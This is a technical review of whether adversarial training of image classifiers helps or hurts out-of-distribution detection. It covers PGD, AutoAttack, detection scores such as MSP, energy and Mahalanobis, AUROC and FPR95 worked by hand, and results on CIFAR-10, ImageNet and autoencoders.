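# Do Adversarial Defences Improve Out-of-Distribution Detection, and What Do They Cost in Accuracy?

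## What is measured, and on which images?

An image classifier sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes. Since the 2010s, researchers have studied two ways it can fail. In the first, someone alters a picture too slightly for a person to notice, and the classifier assigns the wrong class. Adversarial defences are meant to prevent this. In the second, the picture shows none of the listed classes, but the classifier still assigns one with high confidence. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection addresses this by distinguishing such pictures from in-distribution (ID) ones, which come from the same source as the training data.

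Adversarial and out-of-distribution images can both lead a classifier to give a wrong answer with high confidence, which matters when it is used to steer a car or read a medical scan. It is reasonable to hope that a defence against one problem would help with the other. Testing this takes several measurements on several sets of images, because a defence can improve one measurement and worsen another.

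### Classifiers, attacks and adversarial training

A neural-network classifier works in two stages. Most of the network turns the image into a list of numbers, its features. A last layer turns the features into one number per class, the logit, and the softmax function converts the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

With three classes and logits of 5, 2 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.95, 0.05 and a little under 0.01, and the classifier predicts the first class. The probabilities always sum to one, so the network divides all of the probability among the classes it was trained on, whatever the image shows. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability assigned to the correct class $y$.

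*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines an adversarial example as a valid image that is within a distance ε of a correctly classified image but that the classifier assigns to a different class. The limit ε is the perturbation budget, and its meaning depends on how distance is measured. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of defended classifiers, allows 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

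The two budgets allow different changes to an image. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in all. Changing every value by 8/255, the most the ℓ∞ budget allows, gives a change of Euclidean length 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. But the ℓ2 budget lets an attacker change a single value by half its range, about sixteen times the ℓ∞ limit. Robustness under one norm therefore does not guarantee robustness under the other.

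To find adversarial examples, most researchers start with projected gradient descent (PGD). It assumes a white-box attacker, one who knows the network's weights, and it repeats one update:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection back into the permitted region. In practice the attack runs like this:

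1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which shows for each pixel value whether raising or lowering it increases the loss.
3. Move every value by α in the harmful direction. Only the sign of the gradient counts, since the ℓ∞ limit makes it no dearer to change all the values than to change one.
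4. Pull back any value that has strayed more than ε from the original or left the valid range.
5. Repeat for a fixed number of steps.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained their CIFAR-10 network against a PGD attacker that could change each pixel value by up to 8 on the 0–255 scale, using seven steps of size 2. Seven such steps could change a value by 14, so PGD's projection is needed to keep the change within 8.

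Robust accuracy, the share of ID test images still classified correctly under attack, depends heavily on the strength of the attack. The defended network of Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of unmodified test images correctly, but 56.1% under an attack with a single gradient step, 50.0% under seven PGD steps and 45.8% under twenty. In practice, measured robust accuracy is an upper bound, because it counts the images on which the attacks tried so far have failed. Croce and colleagues point out that computing the exact value is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer.

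PGD can also fail for reasons that have little to do with robustness, such as a badly chosen step size or a vanishing gradient. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks towards zero as the probability of the correct class approaches one. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant changes no prediction, but it can push that probability so close to one that the gradient is rounded to zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 defence whose gradients had nearly vanished in this way. PGD was ineffective against it until they divided the logits by a constant.

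Croce and Hein responded with AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one with cross-entropy and one with a loss that doesn't change when the logits are rescaled. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box method that queries the network but uses no gradients. Each attack runs only on the images that survived the previous ones. Croce and Hein tested the ensemble on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers and found a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but two cases, by more than 10% for 13 models. AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness. For one defence with a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%, AutoAttack found 18.50%, and Croce and colleagues then lowered this to 7.40% by restarting Square Attack 30 times.

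Adversarial training is the defence that has stood up best to such scrutiny. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the permitted change δ that raises the loss most, and the trainer solves the outer minimum by choosing weights that keep this loss low on average over the data distribution $D$. At every training step, the trainer runs PGD on a batch of images against the current weights, then updates the weights on the attacked images with their original labels. A seven-step attacker adds seven extra forward and backward passes per batch. TRADES, a widely used variant, instead takes the cross-entropy on the unmodified image and adds a penalty for the largest change in the output probabilities that an attacker can cause.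 A weight β on the penalty controls how much ordinary accuracy the trainer gives up for robustness.

Every term in both objectives concerns a training image and its neighbourhood, and none refers to OOD images, so any effect adversarial training has on OOD detection is a side effect.

### Scores and thresholds

An OOD detector computes a score $S(x)$ for each image and compares it with a threshold λ. In *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026), the detector accepts the image as ID if $S(x) \ge \lambda$ and rejects it as OOD otherwise. Researchers usually set λ so that 95% of ID images pass, which requires no OOD images. Many scores are post-hoc, meaning they work on a finished classifier without retraining it. Five of them recur in the literature on robustness, and with the signs below, a higher score always means "more likely ID".

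- Maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the probability of the top class, the baseline that Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*.
- The energy score is $\log \sum_i e^{z_i}$, a smooth version of the largest logit, from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*.
- GEN, from Liu, Lochman and Zach (2023), in *GEN*, is $-\sum_i p_i^{\gamma}(1-p_i)^{\gamma}$ over the most probable classes, with γ between 0 and 1; it penalises any departure from complete certainty.
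- The Mahalanobis score, from *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018), is the negative squared distance from the image's features to the nearest class average, after scaling by how much the features vary together.
- The nearest-neighbour score, from Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, is the negative distance from the image's features to the k-th closest training image, with every feature vector scaled to length one.

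MSP and energy are both computed from the logits, but only energy depends on their overall level. Adding 3 to each of the logits 5, 2 and 0 leaves the probabilities unchanged but raises the energy score from 5.05 to 8.05. The overall level can be informative. In an example from the 2020 energy paper, the same classifier gave a top probability of 1.0 to a CIFAR-10 photograph and 0.99 to an OOD picture of a house number, while their energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11.

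GEN uses the predicted probabilities and amplifies small uncertainties in them. For a two-class prediction of 99% against 1%, ordinary entropy is 8% of its maximum, while the GEN entropy with γ = 0.1 is 72% of its own maximum.

These scores don't need to be sensible probabilities to work, because a detector only needs them to rank images correctly. Confidence on OOD images can be very high as long as confidence on ID images is higher. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that a classifier of handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on random noise. Their CIFAR-10 classifier had a mean confidence of 72% on scene photographs, but it still gave them lower scores than CIFAR-10 images in about 95% of comparisons.

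The choice of score can matter as much as the choice of classifier. Sun and colleagues applied several scores to one ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, setting each threshold to accept 95% of ID images. The Mahalanobis score wrongly accepted 9% of SVHN house numbers and 68% of LSUN scenes, while MSP wrongly accepted 60% and 45%. A claim that a defence helps or harms detection therefore applies only to the score and images tested.

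### The images

CIFAR-10 is the usual ID dataset. It has 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes: airplanes, cars, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. The OOD images come from other datasets whose classes do not overlap with these, and are resized where necessary.

| Dataset | What the images show | Usual grouping when CIFAR-10 is ID |
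|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Small photographs of 100 other classes, such as apples and bottles | Near-OOD |
| SVHN | Digits from photographs of house numbers | Far-OOD |
| LSUN | Rooms, buildings and other scenes, cropped or shrunk to size | Far-OOD |
| Textures | Surface patterns | Far-OOD |
| MNIST | Handwritten digits in greyscale | Far-OOD |

Near-OOD images resemble the training data and far-OOD images plainly differ from it. In the benchmark *OpenOOD* (2022), near-OOD sets differ from the ID data only in their classes, while far-OOD sets also differ in style. Its successor, *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), likewise puts CIFAR-100 in the near group for CIFAR-10, because both sets show specific objects, and SVHN, Textures and MNIST in the far group. The division is partly subjective. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training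 Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) measured the distances with CLIP, a model that places images and text in a common space, and put SVHN in a middle group. Krumpl and colleagues, whose ID images are the larger photographs of ImageNet, assign MNIST to a separate "extreme" category.

Far-OOD images are not always easy to detect, either. *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) reports that MSP, applied to CIFAR-10 classifiers with ordinary training, ranked an ID image above a CIFAR-100 image 86.1% of the time and above an SVHN image 88.2% of the time. Across training runs that differed only in random seed, the standard deviation was 3.2 points on SVHN and 0.5 on CIFAR-100. Some runs produced classifiers that confidently labelled SVHN's house numbers as animals or vehicles. A gap of two or three points on SVHN between one defended and one undefended network could easily be due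 to chance.

Some researchers use "out-of-distribution" for a different problem, recognising familiar classes under unfamiliar conditions. A model should still label a blurred photograph of a dog "dog", but it should reject a house number if it was not trained on that class. Zhang and colleagues call the blurred dog a covariate-shifted ID image. They also run a harder "full-spectrum" test, taken from earlier work, in which a detector must accept such images and still reject unfamiliar classes. RobustBench tests recognition of familiar classes under common corruptions, such as noise, blur, weather and similar changes that no attacker has chosen. It measures accuracy, averaged over types and severities of corruption. That measure does not apply to OOD detection, where the unfamiliar images have no correct class. Evidence that a defence helps with fog or blur is therefore not evidence that it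 helps with unfamiliar classes, and papers may use "OOD robustness" for either problem.

### AUROC and FPR95 by hand

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random ID image outscores a random OOD image. Suppose a detector gives four ID images the scores 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.55, and four OOD images the scores 0.85, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40. The ID images with 0.95 and 0.90 each outscore all four OOD images, the one with 0.80 outscores three, and the one with 0.55 outscores two. The ID image therefore has the higher score in 13 of the 16 possible pairs, which gives an AUROC of 81.25%. Guessing would give 50%, and a perfect detector would get 100%.

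AUROC involves no threshold, but a working detector needs one. A threshold of 0.80 accepts three of the four ID images. It also accepts one of the four OOD images, the one with 0.85, so the false positive rate at 75% acceptance is 25%. To accept at least 95% of four ID images, the detector must accept all of them, which lowers the threshold to 0.55. The OOD image with 0.60 is then accepted too, and the false positive rate doubles to 50%. On a full-sized test set, FPR95 is the share of OOD images accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of ID images. It depends heavily on the lowest-scoring 5% of ID images, so a few unusual cat photographs can raise it.

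The two measures can therefore disagree. In the 2020 energy experiments, replacing MSP with the energy score on a CIFAR-10 classifier improved FPR95 on SVHN from 48.5% to 35.6% but lowered AUROC from 91.9% to 91.0%. Papers also differ in which class they treat as positive, which can change FPR95 but not AUROC. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD images as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of ID images wrongly rejected when the detector catches 95% of OOD images.

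Neither measure accounts for how rare OOD images are. If one image in a thousand is OOD, a detector that accepts 95% of ID images wrongly rejects about 50 ID images for every OOD image, detected or not.

### The joint test

An attacker can target the detector instead of the predicted label. In *HALO*, Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025) distinguish two directions of attack. An OOD→ID attack perturbs an unfamiliar image, within the budget, until its score rises above the threshold and the detector accepts it. An ID→OOD attack perturbs a familiar image until its score falls below the threshold and the detector rejects it. PGD works for both if the attacker changes the loss. Against MSP, the OOD→ID attacker makes the output probabilities more peaked, and the ID→OOD attacker makes them more even. Neither attack needs to change the predicted class, so high robust accuracy does not by itself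 show that the detector is safe.

Suppose an attack can shift any of the eight scores from before by 0.08. If the attacker raises only the OOD scores, ID images win 11 of the 16 pairs and AUROC falls from 81.25% to 68.75%. Lowering only the ID scores has the same effect. Doing both closes the gap in each pair by 0.16, which in effect doubles the budget, and ID images win only nine pairs, for an AUROC of 56.25%.

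A full comparison of defences therefore has six entries. The detection figures below come from Lyons Keenan and colleagues' experiments on a TRADES classifier, with CIFAR-10 as ID, SVHN as OOD and GEN as the score. The two accuracies come from Mądry and colleagues' network instead, and serve only as examples of the entries.

| Measurement | ID images | OOD images | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | Unmodified | None | 87.3% |
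| Robust accuracy | Attacked to change the label | None | 45.8% |
| AUROC, no attack | Unmodified | Unmodified | 80.11% |
| AUROC, ID→OOD | Attacked to lower the score | Unmodified | 64.72% |
| AUROC, OOD→ID | Unmodified | Attacked to raise the score | 67.30% |
| AUROC, both | Attacked to lower the score | Attacked to raise the score | 51.83% |

The attacks on detection used 40 PGD steps within 8/255. As with robust accuracy, a stronger attack could only lower these figures, and here no ensemble like AutoAttack was used to check the PGD result.

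Leaving out entries can reverse a ranking. Lyons Keenan and colleagues also tested a classifier with plain outlier exposure, which trains the network to be uncertain on an auxiliary set of OOD images, without attacks. On unmodified SVHN images it reached an AUROC of 99.68%, far ahead of TRADES. Under the OOD→ID attack its AUROC was 0.00%, meaning that practically every perturbed SVHN image scored higher than every unmodified CIFAR-10 image.

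## Does adversarial training improve out-of-distribution detection?

Adversarial training usually does not improve out-of-distribution detection on unmodified images. Three studies of image classifiers published since 2020 found that adversarially trained networks generally separate unfamiliar images from familiar ones less well than ordinary networks do. In the most recent study, the decline was negligible when the training attacks could change images only very slightly and severe when they could change them a lot. The clearest contrary claim comes from novelty detection, where the detector is often an autoencoder (a network that learns to reproduce its input) and there may be no classifier.

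### Six detectors on CIFAR-10

Song, Sehwag and colleagues (2020), in *A Critical Evaluation of Open-World Machine Learning*, tested six detectors with CIFAR-10 as the ID data. Their main classifier was a WideResNet-28-10, a residual network with 28 layers and ten times the usual width. They used PGD for the adversarially trained version, with the same ℓ∞ budget as Mądry and colleagues, 8/255. They tested 1,000 OOD images from each of six sources: MNIST digits, photographs from the VOC12 and ImageNet datasets and from an internet image service, and two kinds of random noise.

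Song and colleagues measured FPR95, which uses a separate threshold for each classifier. This matters because robust classifiers tend to be less confident about everything. If all scores shrank together, the threshold would shrink with them and FPR95 would not change. It rises only if the scores of unfamiliar images rise relative to those of the lowest-scoring familiar images.

Two of the six detectors do not use the classifier, so adversarial training could not affect them. Of the other four, the Mahalanobis score and outlier exposure were introduced earlier. ODIN refines MSP by shifting each image slightly in the direction that raises the classifier's confidence, then dividing the logits by a constant. Like outlier exposure, Network Agnostophobia adds a term to the training loss that pushes the output probabilities towards uniform on a set of OOD images. The table gives FPR95 in per cent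 on unmodified images, before and after the switch to adversarial training.

| OOD images | ODIN | Network Agnostophobia | Mahalanobis | Outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28.2 → 77.9 | 15.6 → 55.2 | 8.9 → 9.4 | 18.5 → 71.9 |
| VOC12 | 17.8 → 65.3 | 25.3 → 61.4 | 10.8 → 63.5 | 23.4 → 68.7 |
| ImageNet | 24.7 → 72.8 | 22.2 → 58.6 | 7.3 → 46.0 | 31.1 → 68.6 |
| Internet photographs | 30.3 → 70.9 | 14.0 → 52.9 | 76.5 → 73.1 | 24.6 → 57.6 |
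| Gaussian noise | 13.3 → 99.9 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 93.7 |
| Uniform noise | 12.1 → 100.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 99.9 |

With adversarial training, FPR95 rose in 19 of the 24 comparisons, stayed at zero in four and fell in one. ODIN failed to flag about a quarter of the ImageNet photographs with the ordinary classifier and almost three quarters with the adversarially trained one, which would make it useless for most purposes.

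After adversarial training, the share of VOC12 photographs that the Mahalanobis score accepted rose from about one in nine to nearly two in three. On MNIST the difference was only five images in a thousand, so a researcher who tested only on digits would have missed the problem.

Song and colleagues also ran the detectors on a second architecture, DenseNet-100, with ordinary training, which gives a rough idea of how much results vary for reasons unrelated to adversarial training. On the three sets of photographs, changing the architecture moved no detector's FPR95 by more than 12 points, while adversarial training raised it by at least 33 points in 11 of the 12 cases. The harm to detection on photographs is therefore real. The only improvement in the table, for the Mahalanobis score on internet photographs, is probably not meaningful, because changing the architecture brought a gain of similar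 size (from 76.5% to 73.9%).

The results on noise are less reliable. Even without adversarial training, outlier exposure accepted none of the Gaussian noise with the WideResNet but 99.5% of it with the DenseNet. Its sharp drop in performance on noise after adversarial training may only reflect how erratic the detector is on images very unlike its training data.

### Many defences, one detector

Song and colleagues used one training method at one budget, so the harm might have been specific to that setup. Croce and colleagues checked this on the classifiers they had gathered for RobustBench, which at the time included 39 CIFAR-10 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness by various methods. They used MSP as the score and computed AUROC against CIFAR-100, SVHN and Textures. The ℓ∞ networks generally did worse than ordinarily trained networks. Because SVHN results vary so much between training runs,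 a pattern across dozens of networks is stronger evidence than a comparison of any single pair.

Some of these networks were trained on images beyond CIFAR-10's 50,000. Extra data is one of the few things known to raise both clean and robust accuracy, and in ordinary training it can also improve OOD detection. Croce and colleagues found no similar improvement in detection for the ℓ∞ networks, so making robust classifiers more accurate may not solve the detection problem.

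The 17 networks trained for ℓ2 robustness generally detected OOD images about as well as ordinary networks. One did better, but it had been trained for detection as well as robustness. The gap between the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ networks could come from the kind of perturbation or from its size, because RobustBench uses one budget per norm, and its ℓ∞ budget allows much larger changes, measured by Euclidean distance, than its ℓ2 budget. Separating these explanations requires networks trained at several budgets under each norm.

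MSP is also only one score, and it depends entirely on the classifier's confidence. The networks might have ranked differently with a detector that uses features.

### ImageNet, one budget at a time

Krumpl and colleagues supplied both missing pieces in 2026. They collected 56 classifiers with the same architecture, ResNet-50, and the same training data, the 1,000-class ImageNet collection, so that the classifiers differed only in how their makers had trained them. Nobody had optimised any of these networks for OOD detection. On each they ran 21 post-hoc detectors against eight OOD sets:

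- two near-OOD sets, SSB-Hard and NINCO;
- three far-OOD sets: iNaturalist's plants and animals, Textures, and the varied photographs of OpenImage-O;
- two "extreme" sets, MNIST and the greyscale clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST;
- one set of synthetic images designed to expose particular weaknesses, such as a failure to notice a broken sensor.

Many detectors have settings that their inventors chose for ordinary networks. Krumpl and colleagues retuned these settings for each classifier using held-out ID and OOD images, so when a robust network did worse, the result can't be explained merely by settings chosen for a different kind of network.

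Fifteen of the 56 networks were trained with PGD at budgets from zero upwards. The network at ε = 0 serves as the control because the attacker could not change its training inputs. The AUROC column gives the average that Krumpl and colleagues reported over all 21 detectors and eight OOD sets, and the last column gives the difference from the control.

| Training budget | Clean accuracy (%) | Mean AUROC (%) | Change in AUROC (points) |
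|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0 | 75.90 | 88.90 | – |
| ℓ2, ε = 0.01 | 75.69 | 88.50 | −0.40 |
| ℓ2, ε = 0.03 | 75.88 | 88.37 | −0.53 |
| ℓ2, ε = 0.05 | 75.58 | 88.86 | −0.04 |
| ℓ2, ε = 0.1 | 74.86 | 88.53 | −0.37 |
| ℓ2, ε = 0.25 | 74.15 | 87.90 | −1.00 |
| ℓ2, ε = 0.5 | 73.22 | 87.50 | −1.40 |
| ℓ2, ε = 1 | 70.50 | 85.99 | −2.91 |
| ℓ2, ε = 3 | 62.86 | 79.85 | −9.05 |
| ℓ2, ε = 5 | 56.15 | 74.45 | −14.45 |
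| ℓ∞, ε = 0.5/255 | 73.75 | 87.25 | −1.65 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 1/255 | 72.13 | 85.86 | −3.04 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 2/255 | 69.13 | 83.42 | −5.48 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 4/255 | 63.94 | 80.26 | −8.64 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | 54.55 | 70.62 | −18.28 |

No adversarially trained network has a higher mean AUROC than the control, ε = 0. The closest, ε = 0.05 under the ℓ2 norm, trails by 0.04 points, and the two also rank first and second on FPR95. However, the scores in the first few rows do not fall steadily as the budget grows, and differences this small mean little. The study's overall baseline, a separate ResNet-50 with ordinary training, reached an accuracy of 76.19% and a mean AUROC of 89.07%, so even two networks trained without attacks differ by 0.17 points in AUROC. With only one network per budget, it is impossible to tell whether training against a very weak attacker does slight harm or none.

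At larger budgets, detection clearly gets worse. The control ranks an ID image above an OOD image in about eight comparisons out of nine. That falls to about three out of four at ε = 5 and seven out of ten at 8/255. The standard deviations are around ten points, but they measure variation across detectors and OOD sets rather than between training runs, so their size alone is not a reason to dismiss the trend.

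Adversarial training with ε = 1 under the ℓ2 norm lowers the network's accuracy by 5.4 points and its AUROC by 2.9. Raising ε from 1 to 5 lowers accuracy by another 14.4 points and AUROC by another 11.5, so AUROC falls more for each point of accuracy lost. A user who needs only a little robustness can therefore have it without ruining OOD detection, but the ε of 8/255 that is usual on CIFAR-10 would substantially reduce both accuracy and AUROC on ImageNet.

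The series also helps with the question that RobustBench left open, and suggests that ℓ∞ training is not especially harmful to detection. An ImageNet image cropped to 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 per value allows a change of Euclidean length up to 3.04, almost the same as the ℓ2 budget of 3. The network trained at that ℓ∞ budget has the higher AUROC, 83.42% against 79.85%. Networks of similar accuracy also have similar AUROCs. The ℓ∞ network trained at 4/255 and the ℓ2 network trained at 3 differ by about a point in accuracy and less than half a point in AUROC.

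Perturbation size does not explain everything either. Spread evenly over the pixels, RobustBench's ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 changes each value as much as a budget of 3.5 would on ImageNet. The ImageNet networks lost more than nine points of AUROC at 3.5, whereas the CIFAR-10 networks lost roughly nothing at 0.5. Perhaps ten classes leave more room for error than a thousand. Scoring CIFAR-10 networks trained with increasing budgets on the same 21 detectors would show whether the turning point lies elsewhere on that dataset.

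### Is it only the loss of accuracy?

In the graded series, accuracy and detection fall together. Across the 15 networks, the rank correlation between accuracy and mean AUROC is 0.96, where 1 is perfect agreement. The relation is much weaker for individual detectors and types of OOD image. Krumpl and colleagues found a correlation of 0.38 when they did not average over these and included every network with accuracy up to the baseline's.

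A rough comparison with other networks in the study suggests that lower accuracy alone does not explain why adversarial training harms detection. A ResNet-50 trained for 100 epochs with MoCo v3, a method in which the network first learns features without labels, does fit that explanation. Its accuracy of 68.99% and mean AUROC of 84.11% were close to the 69.13% and 83.42% of the network adversarially trained at 2/255. But a network trained on stylised pictures, in which paintings supply the textures, reached an AUROC of 84.65% with an accuracy of only 60.22%. Its AUROC was almost five points higher than that of the ℓ2 network at ε = 3, even though the ℓ2 network was more accurate.

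High accuracy does not guarantee good detection. The most accurate network in the study, trained with a modern recipe called TorchVision 2, classified 80.92% of images correctly and had a mean AUROC of 74.33%. That AUROC is as low as that of the adversarially trained network at ε = 5, which classified only 56.15% correctly. Krumpl and colleagues report that detection improves with accuracy among less accurate networks, then tends to decline again beyond the baseline. Adversarial training accounts for most of the initial rise. Anyone who looked only at that rise, as some earlier studies in effect did, would conclude that better classifiers are always better detectors.

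Calibration is also a poor guide to out-of-distribution detection, because a robust classifier can become better calibrated on in-distribution images while getting worse at detecting unfamiliar ones. A well-calibrated classifier is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%, and the expected calibration error measures the average gap between confidence and accuracy. In the ℓ2 series, this error improved from 3.50% at ε = 0 to 1.58% at ε = 0.5, while AUROC fell by 1.4 points.

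### Which detectors suffer most?

The 21 detectors vary considerably around their mean. As accuracy rises from the most heavily defended networks to the baseline, detection improves steeply for MSP and GEN, which use only the output probabilities. It improves modestly for the nearest-neighbour score and for fDBD, which measures how far an image's features lie from the boundaries between classes. Strong adversarial training therefore harms the confidence-based detectors most. The RobustBench result is based on MSP alone, so it may come from one of the more vulnerable scores.

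Krumpl and colleagues also split the variation in AUROC across the whole study by source. The type of OOD image accounted for 34%, the particular pairing of classifier and detector for 21%, the classifier by itself for 10%, and the detector by itself for 7%. A ranking of detectors made on ordinary networks may therefore not apply to a robust classifier, so someone who has to use a robust classifier should choose the detector by testing it on that classifier. Distance-based scores are the more sensible ones to try first, but the Mahalanobis results on VOC12 show that they need testing too.

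Results from newer detectors don't clearly change this conclusion. *AdaSCALE* (2025) presents a detector that relies on small input perturbations shifting a network's activations more for OOD images than for ID images. This difference persisted in two ResNet-50s adversarially trained on ImageNet, with budgets of 0.01 and 0.05, although adversarial training teaches a network to ignore small perturbations and so might be expected to erase it. The detector also kept its lead over its competitors without any retuning. However, the two values match the smallest and third-smallest non-zero budgets in Krumpl's ℓ2 series, where mean AUROC had hardly moved. If they are the same kind of budget, the experiment was a mild test. The detector may also do worse on a robust network than on an ordinary one, even if it still beats its competitors there.

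All the networks discussed so far are convolutional, meaning that they build up features from small patches of the image. Krumpl and colleagues added four vision transformers, which relate patches across the whole image, and again found that higher accuracy did not bring better detection. These four were trained with AugReg, masked autoencoding, DeiT and sharpness-aware minimisation. Sharpness-aware minimisation is the closest of these to adversarial training, but it perturbs the network's weights, not the image. The results therefore don't show how detection changes with the budget in an adversarially trained transformer, or in a version of CLIP tuned to resist attacks. CLIP learned from a far wider range of pictures than ImageNet contains, so the ResNet-50 curve may not apply to it.

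### Autoencoders and the case for the opposite

Salehi, Arya and colleagues (2020), in *ARAE*, argued that adversarial training improves novelty detection. Their task differs from the one above. All the training images count as normal, with no labels to tell them apart, and the detector must flag anything else. In the MNIST version, the network trains on one digit and the other nine are novelties.

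An autoencoder does this in two steps. An encoder compresses the image into a short code, and a decoder tries to rebuild the image from the code. If the network has seen only normal images, it should rebuild those well and others badly, so the negative reconstruction error can serve as a detection score:

$$S(x) = -\left\| x - \mathrm{Dec}(\mathrm{Enc}(x)) \right\|_2^2$$

But ordinary autoencoders often rebuild unfamiliar images too, because edges and patches of colour are much the same in all images. Salehi and colleagues show that a denoising autoencoder trained on the digit 8 copied a 1 perfectly. The autoencoder detector that Song and colleagues tested had the same weakness. Trained on CIFAR-10 without attacks, it rejected every MNIST digit but accepted 53.5% of ImageNet photographs and 93.6% of internet photographs.

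The remedy in *ARAE* is a form of adversarial training aimed at the code, since there is no class label to attack:

1. For each training image $X$, PGD looks for the permitted change $\delta$ that moves the code furthest, by maximising $\|\mathrm{Enc}(X+\delta)-\mathrm{Enc}(X)\|_2^2$. The ℓ∞ limit was 0.2 for MNIST and 0.05 for the other datasets.
2. The encoder processes the altered image, and the decoder tries to rebuild the original $X$ from the resulting code.
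3. The trainer updates the weights to reduce the reconstruction error plus 0.1 times the distance between the two codes.

The penalty on distance makes the encoder place its codes close together, while the reconstruction error keeps normal images distinguishable. An unfamiliar image now receives a code close to those of normal images, and the decoder turns that code into something that looks normal. The network trained on 8s, for example, produced an 8 when given a 1. The output no longer resembles the input, so the reconstruction error is large and the detector rejects the image.

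Salehi and colleagues found that this method matched or beat more elaborate ones on four standard datasets and two medical ones. On brain scans with and without haemorrhage, it reached an AUROC of 84.8%, against 81.6% for LSA, an autoencoder that also models how likely each code is. On scans with and without tumours, it reached 97.0%, against 95.6% for LSA.

These margins are not large for the amount of data. Even if all 200 haemorrhage images had been available for testing, the standard error of an AUROC near 85% would be close to three points. The methods also differ in overall design, so it is hard to say how much of the advantage came from the attacks. The digit example is more persuasive about the mechanism, because the comparison there is with a denoising autoencoder, which learns to remove random noise rather than adversarial perturbations.

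Even if the improvement is genuine, it would not contradict the results on classifiers, because the same change in the network can have opposite effects on the two kinds of detector. Song and colleagues found that after adversarial training the features of OOD images overlapped heavily with those of CIFAR-10. This hurts a detector that reads features or logits, since two images with the same features get the same score. In *ARAE*, unfamiliar images also end up with codes like those of normal images, but the detector compares the decoder's output with the original image, which still contains what the encoder discarded. The more the encoder discards, the larger the difference available for detection.

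The starting points also differ. An ordinary autoencoder that accepts half of the ImageNet photographs has much more room for improvement than an ordinary classifier that accepts 7.3% of them using a Mahalanobis score. The number of normal classes probably matters less. Salehi and colleagues also tested their method on COIL-100, a set of photographs of 100 objects from many angles, with one, four or seven objects as the normal class, and it performed well with several.

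An experiment could test this explanation by training the same autoencoder at a range of budgets including zero, as in the ResNet-50 series, and scoring each version on unmodified images both by the distance from an image's code to the nearest training code and by reconstruction error. If the explanation is right, a larger budget should lower the AUROC of the distance score and, at least at first, raise that of the reconstruction score. If both fall, the advantage of *ARAE* came from something else in its design.

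Later papers on robust novelty detection claim less. *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection* (2021) presents a defence called PrincipaLS and credits it with better resistance to attack, which is different from better detection of unmodified novelties. *RODEO* (2025), a method that trains on both attacks and artificial outliers, averages 83.7% on unmodified images across several novelty-detection datasets. EXOE, a detector built on CLIP with no defence against attacks, averages 86.5%. The two methods differ in more than robustness, so the 2.8-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of the defence. Still, *RODEO* treats a slight loss on unmodified images as acceptable in exchange for robustness, whereas *ARAE* had promised a gain.

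## Why does clean accuracy fall?

Adversarial training reduces accuracy on ordinary images as well as detection performance. In the ImageNet series of Krumpl and colleagues, clean accuracy fell from 75.90% for the model trained without attacks to 54.55% for the one trained at a budget of 8/255. Researchers disagree about the cause. Some attribute the loss to the images, whose most useful features may be ones that an attacker can reverse. Others attribute it to training, which may use too few images or push the boundary between classes further away than necessary. On CIFAR-10, extra data and larger networks have raised clean and robust accuracy together, which suggests that training accounts for much of the loss.

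### Useful but fragile features

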